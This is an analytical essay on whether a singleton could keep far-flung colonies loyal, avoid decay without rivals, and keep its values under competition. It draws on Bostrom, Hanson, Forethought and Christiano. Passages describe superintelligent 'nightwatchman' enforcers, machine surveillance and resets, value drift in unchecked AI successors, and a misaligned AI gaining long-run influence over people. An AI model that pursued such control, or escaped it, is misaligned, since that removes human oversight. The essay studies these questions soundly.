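If a singleton has a billion colonies, keeping the chance that at least one defects below 1% requires each colony's chance of defecting to be below about 1 in 100 billion. Over a billion years, that allows each colony a yearly failure rate of only about 1 in 10²⁰. Even if each colony had only a one in a million chance of defecting over its lifetime, the singleton should expect about a thousand defectors.

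Extra settlements protect a singleton against natural disasters, but each one is another place where a revolt can start. In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Jordan Stone (2025) applies this reasoning to disasters that could destroy a galaxy-wide civilisation. Stone argues that if such disasters are physically possible, somebody will almost certainly cause one eventually, because there will be so many independent groups and so much time.

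This conclusion assumes that the risk of defection doesn't fall too quickly. If a colony's chance of defecting halves every century, its total risk never exceeds twice that of the first century. The conclusion also assumes that colonies defect independently. If they all run the same design, a billion colonies may be hardly more likely to produce a defector than one, but a flaw in the design could make them all defect at once.

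### What one defector could do

A thousand defectors among a billion equal colonies would hold a millionth of the resources. If they could only keep their own star systems, the loss to the singleton would be negligible, and the 1% standard would be far too strict.

A defecting colony might attack its neighbours. The loyal colonies' numbers would then help only if enough of them could join forces in time. Suppose every loyal colony keeps 1% of its resources in reserve and the defector attacks with everything it has. If defence has no advantage, a hundred loyal colonies together can match the defector. The hundred star systems nearest the Sun all lie within a little over 20 light-years, so in a region like ours help could arrive within a few decades. If defence has a hundredfold advantage, the first colony attacked could match the defector by itself. Even if the defector prepared in secret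 for a thousand years, it would still have only one star system's resources.

A defector at the edge of unclaimed space is more dangerous because it can keep growing. Suppose the singleton's frontier is nearly flat and advances at half the speed of light, while the defector sends out probes at 99% of the speed of light. If whoever arrives first keeps each galaxy, the defector gets everything within about 60 degrees of the direction in which the frontier is moving. If the singleton's own probes travel at 98.9%, this angle shrinks to less than three degrees. A singleton without rivals could safely expand slowly, but only if it can trust the colonies at its frontier.

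According to Forethought, even if every other star system were safe from conquest, one rogue system could start a wasteful race for unclaimed resources, create suffering on an astronomical scale, or destroy everything within reach. Stone guesses that there is a 50% chance that physics allows such destruction through a bubble of more stable space, and a 20% chance that it allows strange matter, a hypothetical substance that would convert ordinary matter on contact. Stone thinks the most likely motive for destroying everything would be a wish to end enormous suffering.

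These are guesses about physics that nobody can yet test. But if such a weapon is possible, a billion loyal colonies can't make up for one defector that uses it, and a singleton that wants to survive needs a failure rate of around 1 in 100 billion.

### Colonists that want to obey

Bostrom regards control over cosmic distances as fundamentally a technical problem. He suggests that a singleton could give every coloniser a fundamental desire to obey its basic laws. One law would require colonisers to ensure that any descendants share this desire. Another would require stricter checks as technology improves, so that the chance of defection approaches zero. Since the colonisers would want to obey, the singleton wouldn't have to send anyone from its capital to punish them.

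To limit the total number of defections, each colony's chance of defecting must fall faster than the number of colonies grows, or there must be few generations of colonies. If each generation has twice as many colonies as the last and each colony is half as likely to defect, every generation adds the same expected number of defectors. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for direct flights would keep the number of generations small, because it needs only two or three stages to reach every accessible star.

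Bostrom adds that a singleton could postpone large-scale colonisation until it knows how to keep its colonies loyal. A patient singleton would lose little by waiting if it were alone, because galaxies pass out of reach so slowly. The possibility of unseen aliens increases the expected loss from waiting, but even a million-year delay is short compared with the hundreds of millions of years that separate the likely starting dates of civilisations.

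*AGI and Lock-in* explains in more detail how machines could keep their goals. Accidental changes to stored data are the easiest problem to solve. Suppose each bit has a one in a million chance of corruption between two checks. If a machine keeps three independent copies and restores the majority version at each check, the chance that the majority is wrong falls to about 3 in a trillion. With five copies, it is about 1 in 10¹⁷. The same method works for calculations, and the extra hardware needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

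Error correction can't prevent changes that occur while a machine is working properly. Bostrom similarly argues that when agents enhance themselves, learn, or combine parts of their minds, the results may surprise everyone. To address this, Finnveden and colleagues propose relying on systems that have had little opportunity to change. The institution could regularly reset most of its machines to a tested state. Less experienced machines would supervise those that need long experience. For important decisions, the institution could start several fresh copies of the original system, give them the facts in different ways, and compare their answers. Forethought likens this to bringing back James Madison and Alexander Hamilton whenever Americans disagreed about their constitution.

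All of this assumes that people can give a machine chosen goals and check that it still has them. Finnveden and colleagues think this problem is probably solvable with enough time and effort, though they don't claim that anyone can solve it yet. A singleton could put more time and effort into it than today's companies can. It could use slow or inefficient machines that are easier to understand, because no competitor would overtake it. It also wouldn't need machines much cleverer than humans.

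They consider the arguments about storing information and suppressing challengers solid, but are less sure that goals would stay stable, because they can't rule out every source of drift. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. Someone could accept this and still doubt that a billion separate colonies could each achieve a failure rate of 1 in 100 billion.

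### Watching the rest

A dominant institution might also rule over people or machines that don't share its goals. Finnveden and colleagues argue that it could build enough loyal systems to far outnumber them, and use those systems for every essential task. A strike or mutiny would then achieve nothing. To have any effect, opponents would have to do something actively harmful, and the loyal systems could watch for that.

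To show that this is affordable, they consider giving every person a full-time machine observer. In 2022, $10 an hour could rent roughly as much computing power as a human brain uses, or more. That is about $88,000 a year per person, but the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. After one more decade at those rates, an observer would cost about $300 to $15,000 a year, assuming the right software existed.

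Surveillance would take a larger share of resources if the people being watched were also software. A singleton that fills its computers with happy lives, and gives each one an observer of the same size, has room for only half as many. The loss would be smaller if the observers also led happy lives. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that such close surveillance would be necessary. They think the institution mainly needs to control powerful weapons and unauthorised space travel, and would no longer need to control space travel once it held every resource within reach. They are most uncertain about computer security, because an attack might do worldwide damage where power is highly centralised. Forethought suggests that a regime might not need any surveillance if it could design citizens who would certainly never rebel.

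For distant colonies, Forethought proposes that every probe carry a "nightwatchman", a superintelligent machine that enforces a short list of rules. It would remain stronger than anyone else in the colony and stop any probe from leaving without a copy of the nightwatchman. It would prevent theft of territory, wasteful races, attempts to destroy the universe and the creation of astronomical suffering, but otherwise leave people to govern themselves. A legitimate authority could send it new rules. This arrangement could qualify as a singleton under Bostrom's definition even if it had no seat of government and the colonies had very different ways of life.

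If all the nightwatchmen share one design, a single bug could affect every colony. Using several designs reduces this danger but makes it more likely that at least one is flawed. Suppose each design has an independent 1% chance of failing. A singleton with one design has a 1% chance of losing everything. If it uses ten designs, each guarding a tenth of the colonies, the chance that at least one fails is nearly 10%, but usually only a tenth of the colonies would be lost. The expected loss is 1% in both cases. The best arrangement depends on whether one rogue colony could destroy all the others. If it could, using ten designs would raise the chance of total destruction from 1% to nearly 10%.

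### Competition among the parts

Even if no colony rebels, the parts of a singleton may compete with one another. If several agencies guarded its borders, and the ones that reported the most threats got the most computing power, honest agencies would shrink. In time, the singleton might endlessly reinvest much of its wealth in defenses against dangers that its own guards had exaggerated, even though it had no outside rival. It could try to suppress all such competition, but then an agency might do its job badly without anyone noticing.

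Competition inside a singleton needn't have this result. A singleton could reward its agencies for accurate reports, as Bostrom's singleton taxes some ways of life and subsidises others. The danger comes from parts of the singleton that can change the rules or deceive whoever enforces them. The need to design trustworthy successors might itself favour some values over others, but that is a separate problem.

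*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 essay, raises a more general objection. It predicts that intelligence will become the goal of the most successful minds. It argues that even a singleton that has defeated all its rivals has to repair itself, police its descendants, watch for anything new and prepare for threats it can't fully foresee, and that all this takes a great deal of thought.

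In the discussion of the essay, a reader suggested that remaining a singleton might not be so hard. Like Bostrom, the reader pointed to the growing scale of organisations on Earth, and added that a stable singleton might already exist before space colonisation begins and would then expand into places that are all fairly similar. The essay's author called this the strongest objection, but replied that Rome, the Mongol khanate, the Aztec Empire and the British Empire had each solely controlled a smaller world, and none had escaped selection. The author thinks a singleton must keep becoming more intelligent, or it will stagnate and break up, and its parts will start competing again.

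These empires are weak evidence about a singleton because all of them had neighbours. The Aztec Empire, for example, fell to Spanish invaders and their local allies after about a century. The empires also depended on officials who grew old, died and had ambitions of their own. It is unclear whether an order without these weaknesses would still decay.

The point about policing is stronger, because insiders can adapt to precautions. But the essay gives no estimate of how much of a singleton's resources policing would take. If it takes a tenth, the singleton can still spend the other nine tenths on its values. The argument that a singleton would spend its resources on its values fails only if the police must keep getting cleverer, so that their share keeps growing. That could happen while technology is improving. Once technology reaches a ceiling, potential rebels can't improve either, and the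 police would mainly need to keep up their numbers.

### A government that forbids colonisation

Hanson thinks rulers would be strongly tempted by a simpler response to the danger of defection, which is to ban colonisation beyond some manageable distance. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, he imagines a strong world government that has brought economic competition, population growth and value drift under control. Independent colonies could undo this by letting their populations explode, changing their values or outcompeting industries at home. They would also lower the status of the central rulers, who would have difficulty supervising them, and one lasting failure could undo all the successes.

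Such a government would have given up nearly everything it could gain, so it would not be accumulating resources. But it wouldn't be spending fully on its values either, if they could use more stars. Suppose it limits itself to a thousand stars. Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion probes could reach 762 million galaxies, so with a hundred billion stars in each, the government would use about one accessible star in 10¹⁷. Its people might live very well, but it would create almost none of the happy lives it could have.

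A patient singleton whose value is linear in resources would have little reason to accept this. The possible gain from expansion is so large that it should settle for a thousand stars only if it were almost certain that expanding would end in a revolt that destroyed everything, including its home. It should be more cautious if it thinks defectors would do something worse than leave the stars empty. If it considers the misery they would create as bad as its own happy lives are good, it should stay at home once the chance of losing everything to them exceeds about 50%.

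Rulers who mainly want to stay in power would forbid colonisation even if the risk of defection were much lower. So would a dictator who only wants a palace on Earth, but that ban would sacrifice nothing the dictator values, and spending on the palace would count as full spending on those values.

Even under a ban on leaving, a single escape would be dangerous. Another of Hanson's readers pointed out that people still escape from North Korea, despite its extremely strict limits on leaving, and asked what kind of tyranny could prevent every escape forever. One ship that escaped Hanson's world government would have a whole universe to settle, and its descendants could become far richer than the government. A defector surrounded by loyal colonies wouldn't have that opportunity, so if a singleton can build machines it trusts, sending them out to claim the stars first is safer than leaving the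 stars empty.

The ban would also leave the government weak if it ever met aliens. Hanson argues in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that a power dominating Earth's civilisation would still face alien competitors in about a billion years. He suspects rulers would care more about immediate problems and might persuade themselves that no such aliens exist.

In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson worries about a world government that is good at the wrong task. He doubts that today's forms of government could manage a whole world for long. But he thinks futarchy, a system he has proposed, might be much more competent. It uses betting markets to choose the policies most likely to achieve agreed goals. If people told a world futarchy to preserve itself and keep its residents pleased, it might prevent any rival from arising and keep spending on its residents while their population comfortably shrank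 towards extinction.

### What control takes away

Surveillance and stability use energy and computing power, and they can also damage the things a singleton wants to spend its resources on. A machine that counts grains of sand loses nothing if an observer reads every message and no one ever has a new idea, but Bostrom's eudaemonic agents enjoy conversation, art and discovery, so the same measures could make their lives much worse.

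Forethought expects that a nightwatchman might have to monitor every large industrial site in its star system, and accepts that some people would find this incompatible with freedom or privacy. Forethought would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the machines would enforce only the agreed rules. Finnveden and colleagues warn that resetting human minds would be seriously wrong, and that some machines might also have minds that matter morally. If a singleton cares about the welfare of all minds, its methods of staying loyal could conflict with its goals.

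The safest way to prevent drift would be to stop change altogether. Finnveden and colleagues note that even an incoherent set of values could survive if an institution prevented anyone from examining it too closely. Bostrom calls a society without experimentation or reorganisation "fossilized" and thinks it undesirable in itself. Such a society would also be unable to discover that it had chosen badly. The physicist Max Planck suggested that scientific progress depends on new generations who see things differently, and Forethought raises the possibility that moral progress does too. If so, parents or rulers who could design their successors' values might end moral progress without meaning to.

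Bostrom thinks a singleton could avoid most of this. It needn't forbid novelty, because it could step in later if an experiment began to threaten its constitution. That works for experiments that go wrong slowly and nearby, but not for a weapon that destroys everything at once, or for a colony whose revolt the singleton would hear of a million years too late, unless someone on the spot can intervene.

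The singleton might need strict control for only part of its history. Forethought suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once the universe has expanded so much that a disaster in one galaxy can't reach another. Most people who ever live might live after that, so only a small fraction would have to live under surveillance. But nobody would then be left to stop whoever controlled a galaxy from filling it with suffering.

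## Whether an order without rivals decays

A singleton could keep every colony loyal and still lose the ability to do what it wants. Its agencies might take centuries to settle simple questions, and its laws might become so interdependent that nobody could change one without disrupting many others. Premise 2 would still be true, because there would be no rebels or rivals, but Premise 5 would be false, as it is for the bakery owner when she falls ill.

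Even slow decay would change how a singleton should spend its resources. Suppose its capacity to use them falls permanently by 1% every century. After 10,000 years it could achieve only about 37% of what it could at the start. If it foresaw this, it would value distant returns much like an agent that discounts them by 0.01% a year. The return of more than 10³² on an intergalactic probe would then justify waiting at most about 750,000 years, less time than even a message would take to reach Andromeda. A patient singleton that expected to decay like this would do better to spend its resources soon and near home.

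### Which systems rot

In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson raises the danger of decay. He observes that some systems keep accumulating innovations as they age, while others become rigid, stop growing and die. His argument seems to need four premises, though he doesn't set it out that way.

The argument starts from the premise that a single integrated system becomes less flexible with age. Software is Hanson's clearest example. Programmers add features and adapt a program to new hardware and customers, and these haphazard changes make once-separate parts depend on one another. Later changes then take more work, so programmers make fewer of them. Restructuring the whole program helps for a while, but they almost always eventually discard a large program and write a new one. Hanson thinks laws become tangled in a similar way. The emperor Justinian ordered a simplification of Roman law, and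 Napoleon later adapted the result and spread it across Europe. Organisms also decline after they mature, and older firms grow more slowly than young ones.

Another premise is that a population of such systems can keep improving even as its members decay, because new members replace old ones. Organisms die, but the biosphere keeps accumulating innovations and spreading into new niches. Hanson suggests that most species may slowly rot too if they live in stable surroundings, and that the few species used to varied and changing conditions eventually outweigh them. Industries with many different firms also keep growing and innovating.

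The argument also depends on this renewal weakening when a few members dominate the population, or when common rules limit how much members can differ. Hanson cites research that found much less innovation in industries with very few firms. He also blames strict, globally coordinated regulation for the rising costs of nuclear power.

Finally, the argument holds only if a world government would be more like an ageing firm or an over-regulated industry than a biosphere. Hanson leaves this open, but he already sees some signs of it. He says policymakers around the world increasingly belong to one community and are reluctant to depart far from its consensus on matters such as medicine, finance and aviation. He adds that empires seem to have consistently risen and then fallen.

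The evidence that an order without rivals decays is uneven. According to a study that Hanson himself cites, old firms grow more slowly, but a firm's chance of dying doesn't depend on its age. Slower growth would hardly harm a singleton that has already settled every star it wants. The research on concentrated industries is about an "inverted U", the idea that innovation is greatest when competition is moderate, so it doesn't imply that more rivals are always better. Empires are also weak evidence, because they all had neighbours. Hanson later added a 2023 study of premodern states by Marten Scheffer and colleagues, which he takes to show that ancient states decayed with time. This is more direct evidence, but those states had neighbours too.

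The mechanism in software also depends on change. If hardware and customers' wishes stayed the same, programmers could leave a working program alone. A singleton that had reached the limits of technology and settled all its territory might be in nearly that position. Its danger of becoming tangled would be greatest earlier, while it was still expanding and learning. A rigid order might then work well for a billion years and fail only when something new happened, such as the arrival of aliens.

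### Nobody to overtake it

Bostrom lists several things that limit the damage when an ordinary state fails, none of which can help a failing singleton. If a state adopts a ruinous economic system, it may fall behind its competitors. Other states may invade, its people may emigrate, and foreign inventions may gradually reach those who stay. Flourishing neighbours may also inspire its people to reform the state or overthrow it.

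One society's example can help change others. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* credits the West's example with an important part in the fall of communism in Eastern Europe. It adds that the new democracies in Spain and Portugal probably encouraged similar changes in Latin America in the 1980s and 1990s. A singleton's subjects could still imagine a better society or read about one in the past, but they couldn't observe one elsewhere.

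These mechanisms mostly repair failures after they happen. Without them, a singleton might be no more likely to fail than a state, but its failure could last much longer. If it became incompetent at everything except suppressing challengers, it could stay that way for as long as its police functioned.

The world futarchy in Hanson's *Beware Competent World Govt* has the opposite problem. It would pursue its goal very effectively, so it wouldn't decay, and premise 5 would be true of it. But that goal would allow its population to shrink to nothing.

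In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, Hanson suggests that governments used to be too incompetent to run most areas of life, so they left much of it to competition, which kept cultures adaptive in the biological sense of being good at surviving and multiplying. A more competent government could run these areas without competition. Places that used this new power for maladaptive goals would decline faster, while those with adaptive goals could do better than ever.

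Hanson expects this greater variety to be highly adaptive in the long run, though the transition might be painful. But such adaptation requires many places with different goals, so that the successful places can replace the others. A singleton might have only one set of goals. If those goals led to extinction, nobody with better goals would be left to take over.

### Managers with less to fear

Nobody can test these ideas on a singleton, but American states once weakened a competitive threat for some firms and not others. When managers run a company badly, a raider may buy it against their wishes and dismiss them. Between 1985 and 1991, thirty states passed laws that made these hostile takeovers harder. The laws barred a raider from merging with the company or selling its assets for three to five years after the purchase, unless the board had agreed in advance. Raiders often relied on those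 sales to pay for the takeover.

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, used these laws to study what managers do when they have less to fear. Each law applied to firms incorporated in the state, wherever their factories were. Delaware, for example, passed its law in 1988, so the economists could compare two factories in New York, one owned by a Delaware company and one by a California company, before and after that year. Both factories were in the same local economy, but the law protected only the Delaware company's managers. The full comparison used about 224,000 yearly records of individual factories from 1976 to 1995.

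| Outcome | Change under the laws |
|---|---|
| Production workers' wages | Up about 1% |
| White-collar wages | Up about 4% |
| Share of factories closed or sold each year | Down about 2 percentage points, from about 9% |
| Share of factories newly built or bought each year | Down about 2 percentage points, from 6–7% |
| Size of firms | No significant change |
| Productivity rank within the industry | Down just over one place in a hundred |
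| Return on capital | Down about 0.8 percentage points, from an average of 21% |

The managers Bertrand and Mullainathan studied closed fewer factories but also opened fewer, and their firms stayed about the same size. Many economic models assume that unrestrained managers build empires, but the only sign of this was in head offices and similar sites, where staff numbers rose by roughly a tenth. The two economists concluded that the average manager prefers a "quiet life" without difficult decisions, and may pay higher wages to keep the peace with workers.

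Productivity fell most two or more years after a law passed, so the fall was probably not just a brief disruption. The fall in the return on capital is less certain, because it nearly disappears when the analysis allows large and small factories to follow different trends.

This is some support for the argument about spending. When a threat weakened, managers didn't invest more in growth, and they spent more of the firm's money on things they presumably liked, such as contented colleagues. But the money belonged to the shareholders, who got less for it. Similarly, if the bakery owner employs a manager and the shop across the street closes, the manager may work less while the owner still has no time for her cello. A singleton could also end up spending on the comfort of whoever runs it, whatever its official goals are.

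The effects were small, but the laws removed only part of the pressure on managers. Their firms could still lose customers to other firms, and some takeovers remained possible. We therefore can't infer from the study how much managers would slacken if they had no competitors at all, or what would happen over many generations.

### Long peace in Japan and China

Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed it from the early 1600s until 1868, is one of the closest historical cases of a whole society without active rivals. After more than a century of civil war, they kept the peace for over two and a half centuries and largely isolated the country. But according to *Asia's little divergence* (Sng and Moriguchi, 2014), the shogun controlled only about 15% of the arable land. Some 260 lords governed most of the rest and kept their own armed followers.

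Amyx (1997), in *Sankin Kotai*, describes how the shoguns controlled these lords. Each lord had to keep his wife and heir permanently in the shogun's city of Edo, now Tokyo, and live there himself every other year. The lords also had to bring gifts and supply labour and materials for castles, roads and dikes. Early shoguns demanded so much that they strained the finances of even the richest lords.

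Amyx argues that the system also served the lords' own interests. In the earlier wars, they had exchanged hostages with their neighbours to guarantee good behaviour, but each lord had only so many relatives to give. Once every lord's family lived in Edo, each lord had a guarantee against all the others, and none had to attack first for fear of being attacked. The hostage system did some of what armies, spies and private alliances had done before. Internal control took many resources, but it brought a peace in which trade and markets could grow.

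Ko, Koyama and Sng (2018) point out in *Unified China and Divided Europe* that one state ruled China for 1,008 of the years between AD 0 and 1800. They argue that unity spared China the expense of competition between states. In 1750 the Chinese state collected about 12 grams of silver per person in taxes, or 6% of what a person needed for bare subsistence. The European average was 58 grams, or 27%. By 1780 the Chinese figure had fallen to 9 grams, while the European one had risen to 77. War was a major reason for the difference, although taxes are an imperfect measure of military spending.

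According to Ko and colleagues, low taxes let China's population grow faster in peacetime. Most of the estimates that Sng and Moriguchi cite show low and stable living standards in both China and Japan from 1700 to 1850. So China seems to have used much of what it saved to support more people, without raising consumption per person. A singleton that valued comfort but didn't control its population could lose its surplus in the same way, even without rivals.

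Sng and Moriguchi doubt that a lack of rivals explains China's low taxes, because Japan had no competition between states either. Just before the Opium War began in 1839, the shogunate collected more than 15% of the income in its domain, while the Chinese state collected at most 2%. They think the difficulty of supervising officials explains the difference. China proper was almost 90 times as large as the shogun's domain and had about 1,500 local magistrates, compared with the shogun's 40 or 50. An urgent document could take ten days to travel the 1,000 kilometres from Beijing to Shanghai. Officials whom the emperor couldn't watch were free to extort money from the peasants, so he had to keep official taxes low to avoid a rebellion.

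In their model, economic growth can make this problem worse, because what the officials take may grow faster than the economy. China's tax revenue shrank after 1750 even though its population was growing. The government also provided less forest protection, famine relief and other public goods per person than the shogunate. This looks like decay without defection, since the same dynasty still ruled but could do less and less. Yet the shogunate's revenue kept pace with its population, so peace alone can't have caused China's decline. If Sng and Moriguchi are right, a singleton spread across galaxies would be in more danger from its size than from having no rivals, unless its distant officials shared its goals.

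Neither country was as safe as a singleton would be. Nomads from the steppe attacked China an average of about 2.5 times a decade, and unity left the whole country exposed when its defences failed. During the Mongol invasions of the thirteenth century, the population fell by about 30 million, or one third. Ko and colleagues find that Europe's population collapsed only once across the continent after the fall of Rome, because of the Black Death.

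Stronger rivals arrived by sea in the nineteenth century. *Geopolitics and Asia's Little Divergence* contrasts China, which gradually disintegrated, with Japan, which quickly unified and modernised. In Japan, foreign pressure helped bring down the shogunate, and the new government carried out drastic reforms. A singleton in the shogunate's position would have had no such rivals, so it might have stayed peaceful for much longer but would also have had less reason to change.

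### Competition on purpose

A singleton without rivals can still use competition. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might maintain different societies within its borders so that people could compare them. A machine singleton could also use evolutionary algorithms, which produce many variants of a solution, keep the most successful and vary those again.

Planned competition can keep participants efficient, just like the unplanned competition that worries Assadi. But whoever sets up a contest can decide what counts as winning, what the losers give up and when it ends.

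Suppose a singleton that values happy lives lets ten regions organise themselves in different ways. On average, the regions get 1% worse each century at turning energy into happy lives, but the best one gets 1% better. If the singleton copies the best region's methods everywhere at the end of each century, its capacity grows by 1% instead of shrinking. The other regions lose their old methods but keep their stars, so they don't have to reinvest everything to survive. The only drawbacks are some duplicated effort and the losses in regions whose experiments fail.

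The weakness of the singleton's contest is that somebody has to measure the results, and no competitor can replace a referee who grows lazy or favours friends. In a market, a firm that misjudges demand loses customers whether or not anyone at the top notices. The protected managers in the takeover study still had boards and shareholders to judge them, yet productivity fell.

Hanson asks whether keeping a world government very simple and modular, with few interdependent parts, would be enough to prevent decay. A reader of his essay proposes that it should deal with planet-wide threats and guarantee human rights, but leave nearly everything else to smaller units. These units could fail one at a time, and the survivors could take over their work. A central government with so few tasks would also have fewer parts that could become dependent on one another. But the singleton could pursue only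 goals that its smaller units chose to share, or that needed little central direction.

Another possible remedy for decay is to reset machines to an earlier state, which Assadi also mentions as a cure for value drift. If a singleton lost 1% of its capacity every century but restored its original version every thousand years, its capacity would never fall below about 90%. The resets should follow a fixed schedule, because a government that has decayed may be a poor judge of whether it needs restoring.

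Programmers can restore an old version of a program, but they still write new ones because the old version no longer suits the hardware or the customers. A restored government would likewise be out of date, and it would have to relearn a thousand years of discoveries or trust its decayed successor's records of them. This would be a serious loss for a young singleton that was still learning fast, but a minor one for a singleton whose technology and territory had stopped changing. A world republic of humans couldn't use this remedy, because it could bring back an old constitution but not the people who had known how to make it work.

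## Whether the winner would want anything except power

Restoring an old version of a singleton helps only if that version wanted something worthwhile. The argument assumes this in premise 3, which is that a singleton wants resources for something other than gaining and keeping more of them. But an agent may have to win a contest to become a singleton, and the contest may determine what the winner wants.

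Suppose the bakery owner took twenty years to outlast the shop across the street, getting up at three every morning and thinking about little except flour prices. When the other shop closes, she may prefer opening a second bakery to playing her cello. Or perhaps the street once had thirty bakeries, and the owners who went home early to practise all went bankrupt. In that case the last owner left never cared for music, even though nobody's tastes have changed.

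### Goals that wear away

Assadi thinks that competition could work in both ways on a much larger scale. If it changes what the main decision-makers value, a later chance to stop competing may come too late, because whoever gets that chance will already have the values they acquired by competing. A world government formed then could choose its future freely and still choose one that hardly anybody at the start would have liked.

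One of Assadi's examples is a world run by digital minds. They might be easy to copy and alter, so competition could quickly favour the versions that work best. Over many rounds the minds might become more focused and more devoted to their jobs, and either enjoy the work more or be more afraid of doing it badly. Assadi suggests that they might lose "vestigial" goals, as whales lost their feet once feet had no use.

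Competition can eliminate a goal that puts its owner at a disadvantage. A goal that is merely useless can also disappear. Cave fish can lose their eyes this way, because a fish with damaged eyes does as well in the dark as any other, and the damage builds up over generations. An agent that plans to create happy lives in a billion years could lose that goal either way. The goal may slow the agent down now, and even if it doesn't, competition won't weed out copies in which errors have changed the goal.

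The present may be a poor guide to how strong these effects are. Most people today have more than they need to survive, and countries keep practices that seem to put them at a disadvantage, such as restricting nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels. Assadi gives two reasons why this freedom may not last. If a fixed stock of resources can yield only so much wealth, incomes must eventually stop growing, and a rising population could push them back towards subsistence. Technology has also been changing so fast that practices suited to it have little time to spread before it changes again. Once technology stabilizes, selection will have time to eliminate less competitive practices.

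### Copying the competitor

The best general reply is the strategy-stealing assumption, which Shulman's Eudaimonians relied on when they raced the Locusts. The name comes from a proof about certain two-player games in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a strategy that always won, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy as if she had moved second. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy.

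In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI safety researcher Christiano (2019) applied the idea to competition between people and an AI whose goals differ from those its makers intended. The assumption is that whatever the AI does to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people of similar size can do something equivalent and gain about as much. It is about "flexible influence", which its owner can use later for whatever it turns out to want. The bakery owner's savings are flexible in this sense because she can spend them on cello lessons as easily as on an oven.

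Suppose that people who want happy lives own nine tenths of all resources, and an agent that wants paperclips owns the other tenth. The people could divide into nine groups, each as rich as the paperclip-maker, and each group could copy the paperclip-maker's best moves. Each group could then expect to get at least as much as the paperclip-maker. About nine tenths of future resources should therefore still go to happy lives, however long the contest lasts. If this is right, competition doesn't erode values.

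Christiano made this assumption for the sake of argument, and the researcher Wei Dai questioned in the comments under the post whether much could be concluded from it. Flexible influence is valuable only if there is still time to use it well, and people make mistakes that a better strategist would exploit. People may also care too little about the distant future. Suppose they own 80% of everything but devote only a quarter of it to long-run aims, while an AI owns the other 20% and devotes all of it. Each side then devotes 20% of the total to the long run, so the AI can expect half of the distant future instead of a fifth.

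Christiano answered that such a gap gives the AI only a one-time advantage. In the example, the people's share of the long-run contest falls to one half and stays there. Dai replied that even one such loss could mean losing much of what the universe has to offer. Christiano shared some of this concern, particularly that people might hand their resources to an AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. For premise 3, though, it matters a lot that the loss happens only once, because a goal that keeps half its share survives the contest, whereas one that loses 1% in every round eventually vanishes.

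### Waste that a treaty can prevent

One philosopher who has analysed these contests distinguishes two problems that are easy to confuse. Some contests are coordination problems, like an arms race, in which all parties would prefer to slow down. They have a reason to agree to do so, and better ways to verify promises would help.

Other contests put good values at a disadvantage even if nobody is making a mistake. Suppose burning a galaxy lets a civilisation reach the next one 1% faster. A paperclip-maker would sign a treaty against this, since it wants the galaxy for paperclips. An agent that wants to expand as fast as possible has no reason to sign, because the treaty forbids what it wants to do. It might also like building weapons, in which case an arms race would be no sacrifice for it either.

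Not every power-maximiser would refuse a treaty. In the earlier contest over a third galaxy, both players ended up with less than if they had shared it. An agent whose final goal is to own as much as possible at the end should therefore agree to a split. The treaty fails only with an agent that values speed, or the act of consuming, for its own sake. Even that agent gains no lead by burning another galaxy once its probes have reached the speed limit set by dust.

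Where the disadvantage is real, the obvious remedy is to stop power-maximisers from arising or growing strong. But a coalition that could do this everywhere would already have much of the control that defines a singleton. It would have to form before the power-maximisers were strong enough to resist it, and it might turn out worse than the competition it prevented.

### Other handicaps

Scruples can also slow an agent down. An agent with firm moral rules won't lie, steal or break treaties, as a paperclip-maker might. The fastest way to build an industry might involve billions of miserable workers. The paperclip-maker would value them only as a means of production, but the Eudaimonians would count their misery as a loss even if it helped win the war. They would have to use a slower method or accept some of the misery they were fighting to prevent.

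Good agents may have more to protect as well. If they care about fragile human beings, they must keep air, food and a mild climate available during a war between machines, and an enemy can threaten those people to extract concessions. Some values are also probably easier to spread than others, and an agent whose values spread easily could win over its rivals' supporters and have them fight on its behalf.

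Competition can also favor recklessness. Imagine two groups with equally fast probes that start from the same place and want the same galaxies. One launches at once. The other spends a century discussing whether to settle the universe at all and what it would do there, so it arrives everywhere a hundred years late. If whoever arrives first keeps each galaxy, the second group gets nothing. The reckless group may have made a terrible mistake, by its own standards, about what to want, but it still gets the galaxies.

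Some of these disadvantages may be smaller than they look. An agent that never breaks a treaty will find allies more easily than one that breaks them whenever that helps it. Values that spread easily might be kind ones, and a cruel agent could also have rigid rules or something fragile to protect. People who list the ways good values might lose can also be tempted to pick the ideal opponent for each. Some possible goals will have an advantage over ours, but that matters only if agents with those goals take part and are strong enough to use it. Pure power-maximisers are the most worrying case because a contest could produce them even if nobody designed one. An agent becomes a little more like them each time it comes to enjoy a useful activity for its own sake, as the bakery owner comes to enjoy baking.

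### Successors that nobody checks

An agent can also save resources by not caring what its successors want. Its successors include copies, distant colonies and improved versions of itself. If the Eudaimonians build a cleverer machine to lead their next expansion, they have to make sure that it still wants happy lives. An agent that is content with any powerful successor can skip this check. Some countries lost colonies whose loyalty they had never secured, yet they shaped the world more than countries that founded none.

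A forum writer who develops this argument thinks there is a more than 30% chance that competition will keep influencing values indefinitely. On this view, selection favours agents that preserve their values imperfectly. Agents need some checks to stop their descendants from soon wanting something else, but those that check everything have few descendants.

The following model, with invented numbers, shows how a best level of checking can arise. An agent spends a share c of its resources on checking its successors and the rest on building them. Without any checking, a tenth of them end up with different values, and this fraction falls exponentially as c rises. Relative to the largest number of successors it could have built, the number that share its values is

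(1 − c) × (1 − 0.1 × e^(−100c)).

| Share spent on checking | Successors whose values change | Faithful successors |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.90 |
| 2.3% | 1% | 0.97 |
| 10% | Less than 0.001% | 0.90 |

An agent that checks its successors' values until it is practically certain of them does no better than one that never checks. Under the best policy, 1% of successors change values in each generation, so after 100 generations only about 36% of the lineage would still hold the founder's values.

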